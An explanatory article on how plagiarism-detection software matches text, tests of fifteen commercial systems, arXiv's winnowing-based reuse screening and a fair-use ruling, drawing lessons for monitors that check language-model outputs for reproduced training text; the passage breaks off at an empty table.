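# What automated plagiarism detection teaches about monitoring model outputs for reproduction

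## How similarity detectors work and how their errors are counted

Text-matching software compares a text with a large collection of others and marks the passages that appear in both. Universities and publishers use it to look for plagiarism, the use of someone else's words or ideas without credit where readers expect original work. The best-known product, Turnitin, dates from 1999, and researchers have tested such systems for about as long.

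AI companies now face a related problem because language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes reproduce passages of the text they learn from. Lemley and Cooper (2026) count more than one hundred pending lawsuits that allege copyright infringement by generative AI in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*. A growing number of these lawsuits concern output that matches or resembles a protected work. In November 2025, a regional court in Munich held that song lyrics in a model's output infringed copyright. Companies therefore run output monitors, software that checks what a model writes, during or after generation, and can block, label or report it. Some monitors look for reproduced text, and others look for dangerous content.

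Few independent tests of output monitors exist so far. Plagiarism detectors have been independently tested for two decades, and their typical failures are well known: false alarms, missed paraphrases, weak results when copying is rare, and reviewers who trust the score too much. Which of these weaknesses to expect in output monitors depends largely on the step at which each one arises.

### From text to flag

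Suppose a student hands in a 2,000-word essay on a river town's history, and 300 of its words come from a local-history website. The detector compares the essay with its reference corpus, the collection of texts it has on file. Turnitin's corpus contains current and archived web pages, thousands of periodicals and journals, and papers that other students have submitted.

Comparing the essay in full with every document in a corpus of that size would take too much computing. Most detectors therefore work in two stages, according to Foltýnek, Meuschke and Gipp's *Academic Plagiarism Detection* (2019), a review of 239 research papers. A fast search narrows the corpus to a small set of candidate sources, and a slower comparison then lines up the essay with each candidate.

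Before the search, the software typically converts the text to lower case and strips out punctuation, and it may also drop very common words or reduce words to their stems. It then splits the text into n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, tokens or characters. A 2,000-word essay yields 1,996 overlapping five-word n-grams. Many detectors put each n-gram through a hash function, which turns a string of any length into a short number and always gives the same number for the same string. A set of these hashes forms the document's fingerprint, which the software uses in place of the full text during the search. Some systems save space by keeping only a sample of the hashes, chosen by a rule such as winnowing.

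Looking up a fingerprint in an index is quick, but two different n-grams occasionally produce the same hash, which looks like a match. Developers can tolerate these false matches in the search stage because the later comparison will discard them. Missing a source is worse, because the comparison can't recover it.

In the comparison stage, the software looks for seeds, which are short stretches of text that the essay and the candidate share. It extends each seed as far as it can, joins neighbouring seeds if the gap between them is small in both documents, and discards fragments that are too short to mean much. Allowing larger gaps keeps a match together when the copier has changed a few words, while setting a low minimum length lets in stock phrases that thousands of writers use.

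The similarity score is the share of a text that a detector matches to its reference corpus. If the software finds all 300 copied words and nothing else, the essay scores 15%. (Turnitin's guide for students inverts the formula, giving it as total words divided by matched words, but Turnitin's scores run from 0% to 100%.) The detector flags a text when its score, or the length of a continuous match, exceeds a set threshold.

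The threshold is set by local policy. In a help page on what makes a good score, Turnitin gives no acceptable figure and describes the percentage as a similarity score, "not a plagiarism score". Correctly quoted passages, bibliographies and common phrases all count as matches. A match also doesn't show which text was copied from the other. In a scenario from the company's student guide, Eric gets hold of Jane's paper and submits it first, scoring 25%. Jane submits her own work a few days later and scores 100%, because Eric's copy is already in the corpus.

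A person therefore has to make the final decision about whether the matched passages are legitimate reuse, plagiarism or a false alarm. *Testing of Support Tools for Plagiarism Detection* (Foltýnek, Dlabolová and colleagues, 2020) states, "Software cannot determine plagiarism". Accepting the software's flag, or the absence of one, without checking the evidence is overreliance, which psychologists also call automation bias.

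### One sentence, copied three ways

How much a detector finds depends on what the copier did to the words. Say the history website contains this sentence:

> The river flooded the lower town twice in the spring of 1931, and most families moved uphill.

A verbatim copy repeats it exactly. A near-verbatim copy follows it with small changes:

> The river swamped the lower town twice in the spring of 1931 and most households moved uphill.

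A paraphrase keeps the content and rewrites the wording throughout:

> Spring floods struck twice in 1931, driving most people from the low-lying streets to higher ground.

The original has 17 words and therefore 13 five-word n-grams, all of which a verbatim copy shares. In the near-verbatim version, the missing comma makes no difference because cleaning also strips it from the original. The two swapped words matter more because each changes every n-gram that contains it, leaving only 7 of the 13 matching. Those seven form an unbroken run of 11 words, so a detector with a minimum match of 10 words would still catch the sentence. One with a minimum of 15 would not, unless it allows gaps within a match. The paraphrase shares no five-word n-gram with the original, and their longest common run is "twice in".

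Foltýnek and colleagues' review orders the forms of plagiarism by how much of the source survives: its characters, its syntax, its meaning, or only its idea. It treats translation as the ultimate paraphrase. Comparing texts cannot detect ghostwriting, since there is no source to find. Methods that compare only characters work best on text with little or no disguise. Detecting more heavily disguised plagiarism requires software that also compares sentence structure or meaning. Such software can mistake honest work for plagiarism, because two honest accounts of the same flood will also share their content.

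### Counting the errors

A detector can make two kinds of error: missing a copy and flagging an innocent text. Recall is the share of copies that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of innocent texts that it flags. Researchers measure both on a test set in which they already know which texts are copies. Lowering the threshold for flagging a text catches more copies but also flags more innocent texts.

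Anyone who has to act on the flags needs another figure, precision, which is the share of flagged items that are real cases. Precision depends on the first two measures and also on the base rate, the share of all items that are real cases before anyone runs a check:

precision = recall × base rate / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The numerator is the share of all items that the detector flags correctly, and the denominator is the share that it flags, correctly or not. In an invented example, a detector with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 2% checks 10,000 essays at each of two universities. Copying appears in 5% of essays at the first and 0.1% at the second.

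| | 5% copied | 0.1% copied |
|---|---|---|
| Copied essays | 500 | 10 |
| Copied essays flagged | 400 | 8 |
| Innocent essays flagged | 190 | about 200 |
| Precision | about 68% | about 4% |

The detector has the same error rates in both columns, but the number of copied essays differs. In either case, wrongly flagging 2% of nearly 10,000 honest essays produces about 200 false flags. At the second university, catching all ten copied essays (perfect recall) would raise precision only from about 4% to about 5%. For half the flags there to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall from 2% to 0.08%.

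People tend to overlook this, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson worked out its consequences for software that searches computer logs for break-ins. Axelsson imagined a small installation that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from real intrusions. Even if the software caught all 20 and raised a false alarm on only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would be wrong. At one false alarm per 1,000 harmless records, about 98% would be wrong. Axelsson believed that the person on duty would soon learn to ignore the alarms. The evidence for this came from studies of operators in industrial plants, because no one had tested it in computer security.

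By contrast, when real cases are rare, an unflagged item is almost certainly not a real case, however poor the detector. At the second university, the absence of a flag is right about 99.98% of the time, but it would be right 99.9% of the time even if the detector never flagged anything.

Real detectors also lose precision when what they look for is rare. *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers* (2025) covers three tools for spotting AI-generated images of western blots, a common laboratory test for proteins. If one image in 200 were fake, about 1% of the best tool's flags would be right. In *SITO*, a study commissioned by a software company, Tuzhykov (2026) tested a commercial service that screens messages for fraud and bullying. In the English test for social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving up information or access, the service flagged 92.5% of the harmful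 messages and 4.3% of the harmless ones. About half the messages were harmful, and 95.7% of the flags were right. If only 1% of messages were harmful, precision would be about 18% by the formula, or 8.3% by Tuzhykov's cautious estimate, which uses the unfavourable end of both margins of error. The harmless messages were hard cases by design, so the false positive rate may well be lower on everyday traffic, but a platform would have to measure it.

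Recall also varies with the mix of cases. Across all languages, the same service caught 95.1% of messages from perpetrators but only 63.6% of reports from third parties about harm in progress, although Tuzhykov sent those reports without a setting the service offers for them. A single overall figure would hide this gap, just as high recall on verbatim copies is little evidence of high recall on paraphrases.

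### Memorised text and output monitors

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far, and selects one. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers behind these probabilities, to make the training text more likely. Lemley and Cooper stress that weights store statistical relationships, in a format unlike a familiar database. For some passages, though, these relationships are so strong that the model can reproduce the passage. Memorisation is this encoding of specific training text in the weights.

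The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a model is far more likely to reproduce a memorised passage than one that is only plausible. If a model gives each correct token of a 50-token passage a probability of 99%, it will reproduce the passage about 60% of the time. At 50% per token, the chance is about one in a quadrillion.

A model regurgitates when it outputs memorised training text, verbatim or near-verbatim. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, call regurgitation a symptom of memorisation and reserve the word "extraction" for cases where a user sets out to obtain the text. The difference became a point of dispute after The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. The newspaper said ChatGPT had continued the openings of its articles for hundreds of words with only scattered changes. OpenAI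 answered that such prompts were adversarial and not normal use. But Aerni, Rando and colleagues also found overlap when they studied harmless requests, such as writing a letter or a tutorial. For some kinds of request, up to 15% of the text from popular chatbots overlapped with existing text. Not all of that overlap is a problem, since a model needs some memorised snippets to write fluently.

Researchers usually test for extraction by giving a model the first 50 tokens of a training passage and checking whether it produces the next 50. According to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), most earlier work counted only exact matches. Those counts therefore miss a continuation with one changed word, much as a plagiarism detector that requires a long unbroken match misses a copied passage with a word replaced.

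Short matches can wrongly suggest memorisation. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) had the open model OLMo 2 32B complete passages from Wikipedia. It reproduced the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54% of the passages in its training data, but also for 1.84% of comparable passages it had never seen. Roughly 24% of the apparent cases of memorisation were therefore false positives, text that any capable model could have guessed. A match can also come from the prompt, because a model told to repeat a passage will do so whether or not the passage was in its training data. Similarly, PPC Land, a trade publication, points out that when a chatbot fetches a web page to answer a question, the page can reappear word for word in the answer without having been memorised.

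As with Eric and Jane, the match alone does not show where the text came from. The origin matters if a company wants to know what its model has memorised, but not if it only wants to keep protected text out of the model's answers.

According to *Preventing Memorized Completions through White-Box Filtering* (2024), companies have relied on string processing and small text classifiers to moderate output. A string-matching monitor works much like a plagiarism detector. It cuts the output into n-grams, looks them up in a store of protected or training text (sometimes a Bloom filter, a compact structure for testing whether an item is in a set) and acts when the match is long enough. A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to score text for a type of content, without comparing it with a particular source. It flags output whose score crosses a threshold, as in the service that Tuzhykov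 tested.

Cooper and Grimmelmann describe a check of this sort that compares each output with a database of copyrighted works before the user receives it. The check has to finish while the user waits, so nobody has time to review the evidence as an instructor would in a plagiarism case.

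## University text-matching software: a test of fifteen systems

Between November 2018 and November 2019, nine members of the European Network for Academic Integrity from seven countries compared fifteen web-based text-matching systems. Foltýnek and colleagues call it the largest such test to that date. To imitate everyday use at a university, the researchers kept each system's default settings and did not tell the vendors when they would upload the test documents.

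The researchers approached 63 vendors, and 20 agreed to take part. The researchers excluded four products, three because they did not search online sources and one because it accepted only 150 words at a time. Another vendor withdrew after the test documents were uploaded, leaving fifteen. Vendors with a weak product had good reason to refuse, so the fifteen may be better than the market as a whole. Several of the researchers organise conferences that Turnitin, Urkund, PlagScan and StrikePlagiarism.com help to fund, and all four finished in the top five. The researchers disclose this funding and deny that it had any influence, and the test data are public.

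### How the team made and scored the texts

The team prepared a set of documents in each of eight languages: Czech, English, German, Italian, Latvian, Slovak, Spanish and Turkish. For each set, they took a Wikipedia article, copied a third of it word for word, swapped words for synonyms in another third and paraphrased the rest by hand. They did the same with four or five pages from a second public source. For translated plagiarism, they translated half of the English Wikipedia article on plagiarism detection with Google Translate and half by hand. Each set also included an original document that was not already on the web or in the systems, to check for false positives.

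Students often patch a text together from several places, so another document combined five sources. It had 25 paragraphs of about 100 words each, taken from the five sources in rotation. This document also had three versions: copied, altered with synonyms, and paraphrased.

All the sources were free to read. Before the test, one vendor had complained that Turnitin's exclusive access to publishers' databases gave it an unfair advantage, and the team agreed. Using only free sources makes the comparison fairer to smaller vendors, but it means the test doesn't measure the benefit of Turnitin's database access, which is one of the main things its customers pay for.

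Two or three researchers read each report and awarded 0 to 5 points for the amount of copied text the system had found, rather than rely on the system's own similarity score, which they thought could mislead. Five points meant all or almost all of the copied text, three meant more than half, and zero meant one sentence or less. For original documents they reversed the scale, so that false matches lowered the score. A system could average 2.5 by finding about half of the copied text in every document, or by finding all of it in some documents and none in others.

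### What the systems found

The table gives average scores by kind of copying and by type of source. The median is the middle score among the fifteen systems.

| | Best | Median | Weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kind of copying** | | | |
| Word for word | 3.2 (Urkund) | 2.7 | 0.8 (DPV) |
| Synonyms | 2.7 (Urkund, PlagiarismCheck.org) | 2.1 | 0.6 (DPV) |
| Paraphrase | 1.7 (PlagiarismCheck.org) | 1.2 | 0.4 (Dupli Checker) |
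| Translation | 1.1 (Akademia) | 0.2 | 0.0 (three systems) |
| **Type of source** | | | |
| Wikipedia | 3.0 (Urkund) | 2.3 | 0.8 (DPV) |
| Online articles | 2.8 (PlagiarismCheck.org) | 1.8 | 0.5 (DPV) |
| Open-access papers | 1.8 (Turnitin) | 1.2 | 0.4 (Dupli Checker, DPV) |
| Student thesis | 2.1 (StrikePlagiarism.com) | 0.1 | 0.1 (eight systems) |

The systems scored lower the more the original wording had been changed, and nearly all of them failed on translated text. Akademia, a system from Kosovo, did best on translations because it compares meaning, but its corpus was much smaller than those of the other systems. The others mostly matched only the reference lists of the translated documents, where titles and names had stayed the same. Foltýnek and colleagues suggest that teachers can treat a cluster of matches in the references as a possible sign of a translated source.

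The median score was 2.9 for English and Italian, 2.4 for Spanish, 2.3 for Latvian, 2.2 for German, 1.6 for Slovak, and 1.5 for Czech and Turkish. Individual systems' scores varied more between languages. Turnitin scored 3.7 in English and 1.2 in Latvian, while PlagiarismCheck.org scored 2.1 in English and 3.8 in Latvian. Each language had its own source texts, so these gaps partly depend on which documents each system had. DPV's low scores may also partly reflect the lack of Slovenian in the test, since DPV belongs to Slovenia's national open-science portal.

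No system's average score over all the documents reached the 3.75 points that the team required for its top category, "useful". The team rated five systems "partially useful": PlagAware, PlagScan, StrikePlagiarism.com, Turnitin and Urkund. It rated seven "marginally useful" and judged Dupli Checker, DPV and intihal.net unsuitable for academic institutions.

Foltýnek and colleagues conclude that the systems did better on documents with several sources than on those with one, and on the Wikipedia passages alone ten of the fifteen did. This conclusion looks doubtful because the detailed results in their preprint suggest an uneven comparison. Urkund scored 5.0, 4.6 and 2.7 on copied, synonym-swapped and paraphrased Wikipedia text, an average of 4.1. Yet its Wikipedia score was 3.2 for single-source documents and 3.6 for multi-source ones. Both scores could be below 4.1 if the single-source figure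 also includes the translated articles, on which Urkund found almost nothing. The multi-source documents had no translated version, so they were easier.

### A missing source or a failed match

A detector can miss a copied passage because its reference corpus lacks the source, or because the software fails to match the passage to a source it has. The Wikipedia results help to separate these causes. Anyone can download Wikipedia, so every vendor should have it. On passages copied from it word for word, the median score was 4.5, and Urkund scored a perfect 5.0. Across all sources, the median for word-for-word copying was 2.7. Since the copying was word for word in both cases, most of the difference must come from missing sources.

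Some of the gaps were surprising. Only StrikePlagiarism.com found a Czech thesis from 2010 that was publicly available on a university website. None of the fifteen systems found a Slovak paper from an open-access journal. Only Urkund found an open-access book in Turkish. Even intihal.net, a Turkish product, missed it.

The systems missed more matches when text from the same source was reworded. For the Wikipedia passages, the median score fell from 4.5 for straight copies to 3.0 for synonym swaps and 1.6 for paraphrases. The best score on paraphrases was 2.8.

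*Identifying Machine-Paraphrased Plagiarism* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2022) reports a smaller experiment that shows both causes. The researchers assembled documents from passages of one to ten sentences and submitted them to Turnitin and PlagScan, first unaltered and then after paraphrasing tools had automatically replaced some of the words. One tool, SpinnerChief, is designed to change every fourth word by default and every second word on a stronger setting, but it actually replaced about 13% and 19% of the words, respectively. The table shows the average similarity scores for passages from Wikipedia and from student theses at a Czech university.

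| | Turnitin, Wikipedia | Turnitin, theses | PlagScan, Wikipedia | PlagScan, theses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.7% | 5.4% | 65.0% | 22.3% |
| SpinnerChief, default | 74.5% | 4.0% | 19.1% | 12.0% |
| SpinnerChief, stronger | 50.1% | 1.2% | 3.1% | 0.5% |
| SpinBot | 30.2% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Turnitin's database clearly included the Wikipedia articles, so its scores in the first column fell because it failed to match altered text. It scored 5.4% on unaltered text from the theses because its database lacked most of them, and a better matching method would not have helped.

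Replacing a few words disrupts matching so much because each changed word breaks every n-gram that contains it. If 13% of the words change at random, only about half of all five-word n-grams remain unchanged. At 19%, about a third do. Turnitin's scores on Wikipedia are higher than these proportions, as one would expect from software that joins neighbouring matches across small gaps.

In most cases both systems still identified the correct source, so a reader who opened the report could have followed it up. But nobody has a reason to open the report when the score is below the threshold, and Wahle and colleagues point out that it often will be if someone copies only a few paragraphs and runs them through such a tool.

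The two causes call for different remedies. A vendor can fix a missing source by adding it to the corpus, without loosening the matching. Catching reworded text requires a more tolerant comparison (the PAN competitions, covered below, tested many), which raises the risk of flagging honest work. A user who sees only a low score can't tell whether the source was missing, the text was reworded, or the text was original.

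### False positives and conflicting scores

Foltýnek and colleagues conclude that all the systems suffer from false positives, but their test had too few original documents, about one per language, to measure how often. Even a system that marked nothing in eight originals could have a false positive rate of up to 31%, at 95% confidence. A university that wants to estimate the precision of its flags needs a much larger sample of honest work.

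The causes of false matches are clearer than how often they occur. Some systems counted correctly quoted passages as matches because they did not recognise German or French quotation marks, or quotations set off by indentation. Wahle and colleagues found that Turnitin and PlagScan often reported random matches as well as the true source, so even their scores for copied text were slightly too high.

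Reference lists also add a lot of matching text, since two papers that cite the same work should cite it in nearly the same words. In August 2025, *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* tested three manuscripts that chatbots had rewritten, using iThenticate, a version of Turnitin for publishers. (*Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text* (2023) describes the two products as different interfaces to the same engine.) The manuscripts scored 26%, 19% and 14% without the bibliography, and 37%, 21% and 25% with it. At a threshold of 30%, the software flags the first manuscript only when it is set to include the bibliography.

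In a microbiology journal's trial of iThenticate, described in *Converting Access Microbiology to an open research platform*, ten accepted articles had an average similarity score of 15.3%, compared with 32% for nine rejected ones. Most matches in the accepted articles covered only 1–2% of the text and came from authors' affiliations, standard funding statements and stock phrases of the field, although some accepted articles also contained longer sentences identical to earlier work.

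A high threshold avoids many of these false alarms, but a cut-off of 50% catches only the most obvious copying, according to *Ambiguity in Ethical Standards*, a study of academic plagiarism. A paper with a low score may still be plagiarised if all the matching text comes from one uncredited source.

Two systems can give very different scores for the same document because a score depends on the corpus, the matching method and the settings. PlagScan and Docoloc searched the web through Microsoft's Bing, Copyscape used Google, and Turnitin ran its own crawler. Most US publishers also give Turnitin access to their articles, according to *Plagiarism in submitted manuscripts*. In the experiment by Wahle and colleagues, unaltered passages from research preprints scored 84.0% in Turnitin and 44.6% in PlagScan. Passages from the theses scored lower in Turnitin (5.4%) than in PlagScan (22.3%), so no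 fixed conversion between the two scores would work.

Passage length probably matters too. PlagScan had the best English score in the fifteen-system test, 4.0 to Turnitin's 3.7, but did far worse than Turnitin on the unaltered Wikipedia passages in the later test. The fifteen-system test used blocks of about 100 words or more, while the later test included single-sentence passages. Wahle and colleagues observed that both systems found long passages more reliably than short ones.

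The number of copies of a text on the web can also affect what a system reports. Many sites republish Wikipedia articles, often in outdated versions. If a system's own copy of an article is old, it may report many small matches from these sites instead of the one long match a reader would expect. Foltýnek and colleagues warn that a careless teacher could draw the wrong conclusion from the number of matches alone.

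They therefore recommend that vendors drop the single percentage. A report could instead give the number of matching passages, the length of the longest and the average length. The team also assessed the systems' usability on 23 points, giving most weight to the clarity of the reports because a disciplinary committee may have to judge a case from a printout. Docoloc, PlagScan, Turnitin, Unicheck and Urkund did best overall. But only four of the fifteen systems showed the suspect passage and its source side by side on screen, and only Urkund did so in its downloadable report. Matches are harder to check without this layout, and users need to check them because the software produces false positives.

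### Student papers and the fair-use ruling

Turnitin built part of its corpus from papers that students wrote for their courses, which no search engine can supply. Schools that subscribed could choose to archive their students' work, and later papers could then be matched against it. By about 2007, some 7,000 institutions were submitting around 125,000 papers a day. *A comparative study of postgraduate theses in pedagogy and preschool education* puts the total at more than 600 million student assignments.

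Four high-school students from Virginia and Arizona sued iParadigms, the company that then owned Turnitin, for archiving their papers without permission. Both their schools gave a zero to anyone who did not submit work through Turnitin. Three submitted their papers with a note objecting to the archiving, and the system archived them anyway. The fourth used a university course password that the students' lawyer had found online.

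The case depended on fair use, a US legal doctrine that permits some uses of a copyrighted work without the owner's consent. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user takes, and the effect on its market. In April 2009, the federal appeals court for the region that includes Virginia ruled for iParadigms in an opinion by Judge Traxler (*A.V. v. iParadigms, LLC*, 2009).

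The court found that iParadigms used the papers to detect and discourage plagiarism, a purpose unrelated to what the students had expressed in them. This made the use "transformative", even though the company stored the papers unchanged and made a profit. The second and third factors favored neither side. The papers were unpublished and included fiction and poetry, and iParadigms had copied them whole, but it used them only for comparison by computer. No employee read them, and the company sent them only to the students' own teachers.

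The market factor was less straightforward, because archiving a paper makes it harder to sell to another student who wants to cheat. The court accepted that this might happen, but held that copyright protects a work only against being replaced in its market, not against suppressed demand. The students had also testified that they would not sell their papers to students who wanted to cheat.

The students made two arguments about detection errors. They showed that Turnitin could miss paraphrased copying and sometimes missed even verbatim copying, and argued that an ineffective system could not have a transformative purpose. Traxler answered that a use does not have to achieve its purpose perfectly. The students also feared that a college or magazine might one day check their own work, find the archived copy and mistake them for plagiarists, much as Jane scored 100% in Turnitin's example. The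 court dismissed this as speculation, reasoning that anyone familiar with Turnitin would recognise an earlier submission, but this relies heavily on the judgement of the person reading the report.

The ruling gave US vendors a strong argument for keeping full copies of other people's work to detect copying. An AI company could make a similar argument for storing protected texts to monitor its models' outputs, although the court had no reason to consider how such a company trains its models.

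### Changes since 2020

Foltýnek and colleagues planned to repeat their test after three years, but no independent test of similar size seems to have appeared. The market has changed since their ranking. Urkund and PlagScan merged to form Ouriginal, which Turnitin bought in 2021, so one company now owns three of the five best systems in the test.

The merger did not obviously fill the gaps in the corpus. In 2024 an academic at the University of Helsinki, which requires Ouriginal checks for theses, tested the software by uploading the published papers and theses of a research group there. *Ouriginal fails more often than not to detect plagiarism*, a blog post on the results, reports that the software missed more than half of them, although nearly all were free to read. Ouriginal recognised none of the doctoral theses written in the academic's lab. The only doctoral thesis it recognised was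 the academic's own, which it found on an outside website instead of in the university's repository. Google searches for single sentences usually found the originals. For some papers, Ouriginal mainly matched the reference list, a false alarm, and missed the identical source.

This was a small, informal test of one group's work, but the texts were unaltered, so rewording can't explain the result. The academic reported the missing texts to Ouriginal, and about a month later they were still missing.

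Other recent comparisons come from vendors. Scribbr, which sells plagiarism checks, tested twelve checkers in May and June 2024 with texts from 140 sources. Scribbr's *Best Plagiarism Checkers Compared* ranks its own product first with 4.7 points, one point ahead of PlagAware. Scribbr chose both the test texts and the scoring, so it is hardly a neutral judge of its own product. The result may still be informative about Turnitin, whose software Scribbr uses according to the Helsinki post.

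The larger change is that rewording a text now takes almost no effort. The paraphrasing tools in the 2022 experiment swapped individual words, sometimes clumsily, whereas a chatbot can rewrite a whole paper in fluent prose. The three manuscripts from August 2025 all scored below 30% with their bibliographies excluded, and no single source accounted for more than 5%, so they would have passed a journal's automatic screening. Vendors now offer separate AI-writing detectors for text that a chatbot writes from scratch, which has no source to match.

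In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o turn 480 research papers into new proposals and disguise the borrowing. Turnitin identified none of the sources in the 36 proposals they submitted. They did not report checking the unaltered papers with Turnitin, so the result does not show whether it did not have the sources in its database or failed to match them.

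For language models used as detectors, Gupta and Pruthi did separate finding the source from recognising the plagiarism. Given both the proposal and its source, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each recognised the plagiarism about 89% of the time. When the models first had to find the source through an academic search engine, the figures dropped to 51% and 69%. Most of the misses came from the search, so a model that can recognise a paraphrase is of little use unless it is given the right source. These figures measure only recall, because every proposal in the set was a copy, so they don't show how often the models would flag honest work as plagiarism.

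## arXiv's screening for reused text

arXiv is a free online repository where researchers in physics, mathematics, computer science and related fields post papers, often before a journal has reviewed them. Since June 2011 it has compared each new submission with the papers already in the archive, and it attaches a public note to those with a large overlap. It does not check Wikipedia, books or the rest of the web. Within the archive, though, the detector almost always has the source, which removes one of the two causes of missed copies in commercial systems. The people who built the screening have also published how it works and what it found.

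In *Plagiarism Detection in arXiv* (2006), Sorokina, Gehrke and colleagues searched 284,834 papers for shared text. In *Patterns of Text Reuse in a Scientific Corpus* (2014), Citron and Paul Ginsparg, arXiv's founder, extended the search to about 757,000 papers from 1991 to 2012 and asked how much reuse is normal. Both teams used a rule called winnowing to decide which hashes to keep as fingerprints.

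### How winnowing works

The papers in the later search contained about 6 billion words, and so nearly as many n-grams. A detector that keeps only a sample of the hashes has to choose the same ones for a copy as for the original, or it will miss the match. Keeping every fiftieth hash doesn't work, because one extra word at the start of the copy shifts the count. Keeping every hash divisible by 50 solves that problem but can leave long gaps. In *Winnowing* (2003), Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken tried this rule on 500,000 web pages and found a stretch of more than 29,900 characters with no such hash, so a copy of that stretch would have gone unnoticed.

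Winnowing hashes every run of k units, which are characters in the original version and words in arXiv's. It then slides a window of w consecutive hashes along the text and keeps the smallest hash in each window, so at least one of any w consecutive hashes is kept.

Take k = 3 and w = 4, and the sentence "The river flooded the lower town twice in the spring". It has ten words and eight three-word runs, shown here with invented hashes:

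| Three-word run | Hash |
|---|---|
| the river flooded | 52 |
| river flooded the | 31 |
| flooded the lower | 77 |
| the lower town | 18 |
| lower town twice | 64 |
| town twice in | 45 |
| twice in the | 29 |
| in the spring | 83 |

The first window covers 52, 31, 77 and 18, and the software keeps the smallest, 18. 18 is also the smallest hash in the next three windows, so they add nothing new. The last window covers 64, 45, 29 and 83, and the software keeps 29. The fingerprint is therefore 18 and 29, two hashes instead of eight.

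Now suppose someone writes, "Heavy rain flooded the lower town twice in April." This sentence shares six consecutive words with the original. Those six words contain four three-word runs, whose hashes, 77, 18, 64 and 45, fill a whole window. The smallest hash in that window is 18 regardless of the surrounding words, so the software keeps 18 for both texts and finds the match.

The same reasoning works for any k and w. A run of n units contains n − k + 1 k-grams, so a shared run of w + k − 1 units contains w of them, enough to fill one window. The algorithm chooses a hash based only on the window's contents, so it chooses the same one in both documents.

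Whether the detector finds a shorter match depends on chance. "Storms flooded the lower town twice that year" has only five consecutive words in common with the original, one too few to guarantee a match. The detector still finds the match unless "storms flooded the" and "town twice that" both have hashes below 18. A shared run of two words contains no three-word run, so the detector can't match it except in the rare case that two different runs have the same hash.

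A larger window saves memory but lengthens the shortest match the software is guaranteed to find. On random data, winnowing keeps about 2/(w + 1) of the hashes. Schleimer and colleagues proved that any rule based only on the window's contents must keep at least 1.5/(w + 1) of them to give the same guarantee.

arXiv uses runs of seven words and windows of six hashes, so it is certain to catch any shared run of 12 words. The average sentence in the archive has 20. The formula predicts that the software will keep two hashes in seven, a reduction by a factor of 3.5, and Citron and Ginsparg measured 3.6. In the 2006 version, runs and windows stopped at the end of each sentence, and the software counted matching sentences. Citron and Ginsparg let the windows run through the whole paper and counted matching fingerprints. Their index took up about 12 gigabytes of memory, and arXiv could check a day's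 500 to 1,000 new and revised papers in under a minute.

MOSS (Measure Of Software Similarity) also uses winnowing. Aiken has offered it free online since 1997, mainly to programming teachers. Students who copy code often rename the variables, so MOSS can treat all variable names as identical before it hashes the code. Schleimer and colleagues wrote that no user had ever reported a false positive, meaning an accidental match between hashes. Two students can still write the same few lines independently. The MOSS web page, Stanford's *A System for Detecting Software Similarity*, warns, much as Turnitin does, that its scores do not prove plagiarism.

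### Removing stock phrases

Sorokina and colleagues found the seven-word run "this work was supported in part by", which researchers use to thank their funders, in 12,966 papers. Comparing longer runs would exclude this phrase but would also miss real matches. They instead treated a run as a stock phrase, and ignored it, if it appeared in at least four papers with no authors in common. This removed 429,258 different runs, including "first term on the right hand side" and the names of university departments.

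Citron and Ginsparg refined the rule because a research group may copy a paragraph once and then reuse it in many papers, with changing co-authors, until it looks like a stock phrase. They linked papers that shared an author and counted each linked group once. A run now counted as a stock phrase only if it appeared in at least four unconnected groups. The rule can hide a passage that three or more groups copied independently, but Citron and Ginsparg expected those groups' papers to contain other copied text. They also removed reference lists and, where they could, quotations, and left out papers from very large experiments, whose long author lists would look like reused text.

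MOSS has an easier task because the instructor knows which code every student was given. MOSS fingerprints that code and discards any match with it. A company that monitors a chatbot would have to identify stock phrases some other way. If it used arXiv's rule, it could exempt text it wants to catch, such as the lyrics of a famous song, because hundreds of unrelated websites may carry them.

Even with stock phrases excluded, most overlaps between different authors had an innocent or at least a milder explanation. Sorokina and colleagues found 17,621 pairs of papers by different authors with at least four similar sentences. In half of them, an author of one paper had previously written with an author of the other, so both might have been reusing joint work. The team discarded these pairs, along with some from large collaborations, and moved others to a secondary list, for instance when one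 paper cited an author of the other. That left 677 pairs, under 4% of the original number.

The researchers read the first 20 of these and judged 16 (80%) to be clear plagiarism. The other four included a pair of papers that quoted the same passage from Einstein and a pair by a single author whose name was spelled differently. But these 20 pairs were among those with the most overlap, while 535 of the 677 had only four to six similar sentences. The team's estimate of more than 500 likely cases is about 80% of the whole list, and precision may well be lower among the small overlaps. The secondary list also contained some serious copying. In three of its top 20 pairs, a thesis reproduced tens of pages from a source that it acknowledged but did not quote properly.

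### How much reuse is normal

Sorokina and colleagues set the minimum of four sentences partly by intuition and partly to limit computation. Citron and Ginsparg wanted a firmer basis for deciding which papers to flag. They sorted overlapping pairs into those with a common author, those where one paper cited the other, and those with neither connection. Authors reused their own text about ten times as often as text from papers they cited, and about a hundred times as often as text from papers they did not cite. About 100,000 pairs with a common author shared at least 100 fingerprints, equivalent to roughly 35 sentences.

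Much of this reuse occurred in types of papers where researchers accept it. A physics thesis often includes the student's published articles unchanged, and physicists reuse earlier papers for conferences. Computer scientists mostly don't, because a conference paper is often their main publication. About 7% of the papers that their authors had identified as reviews, theses, conference papers or similar work shared at least half of their fingerprints with other papers, compared with fewer than 0.6% of the rest.

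Citron and Ginsparg then excluded these kinds of paper and counted how many of 127,270 authors had reused text heavily, and how often. They set a higher threshold for counting reuse of an author's own text as heavy.

| Source of the text | Minimum overlap | Authors with more than 4% of papers over it | Authors with at least 24% of papers over it |
|---|---|---|---|
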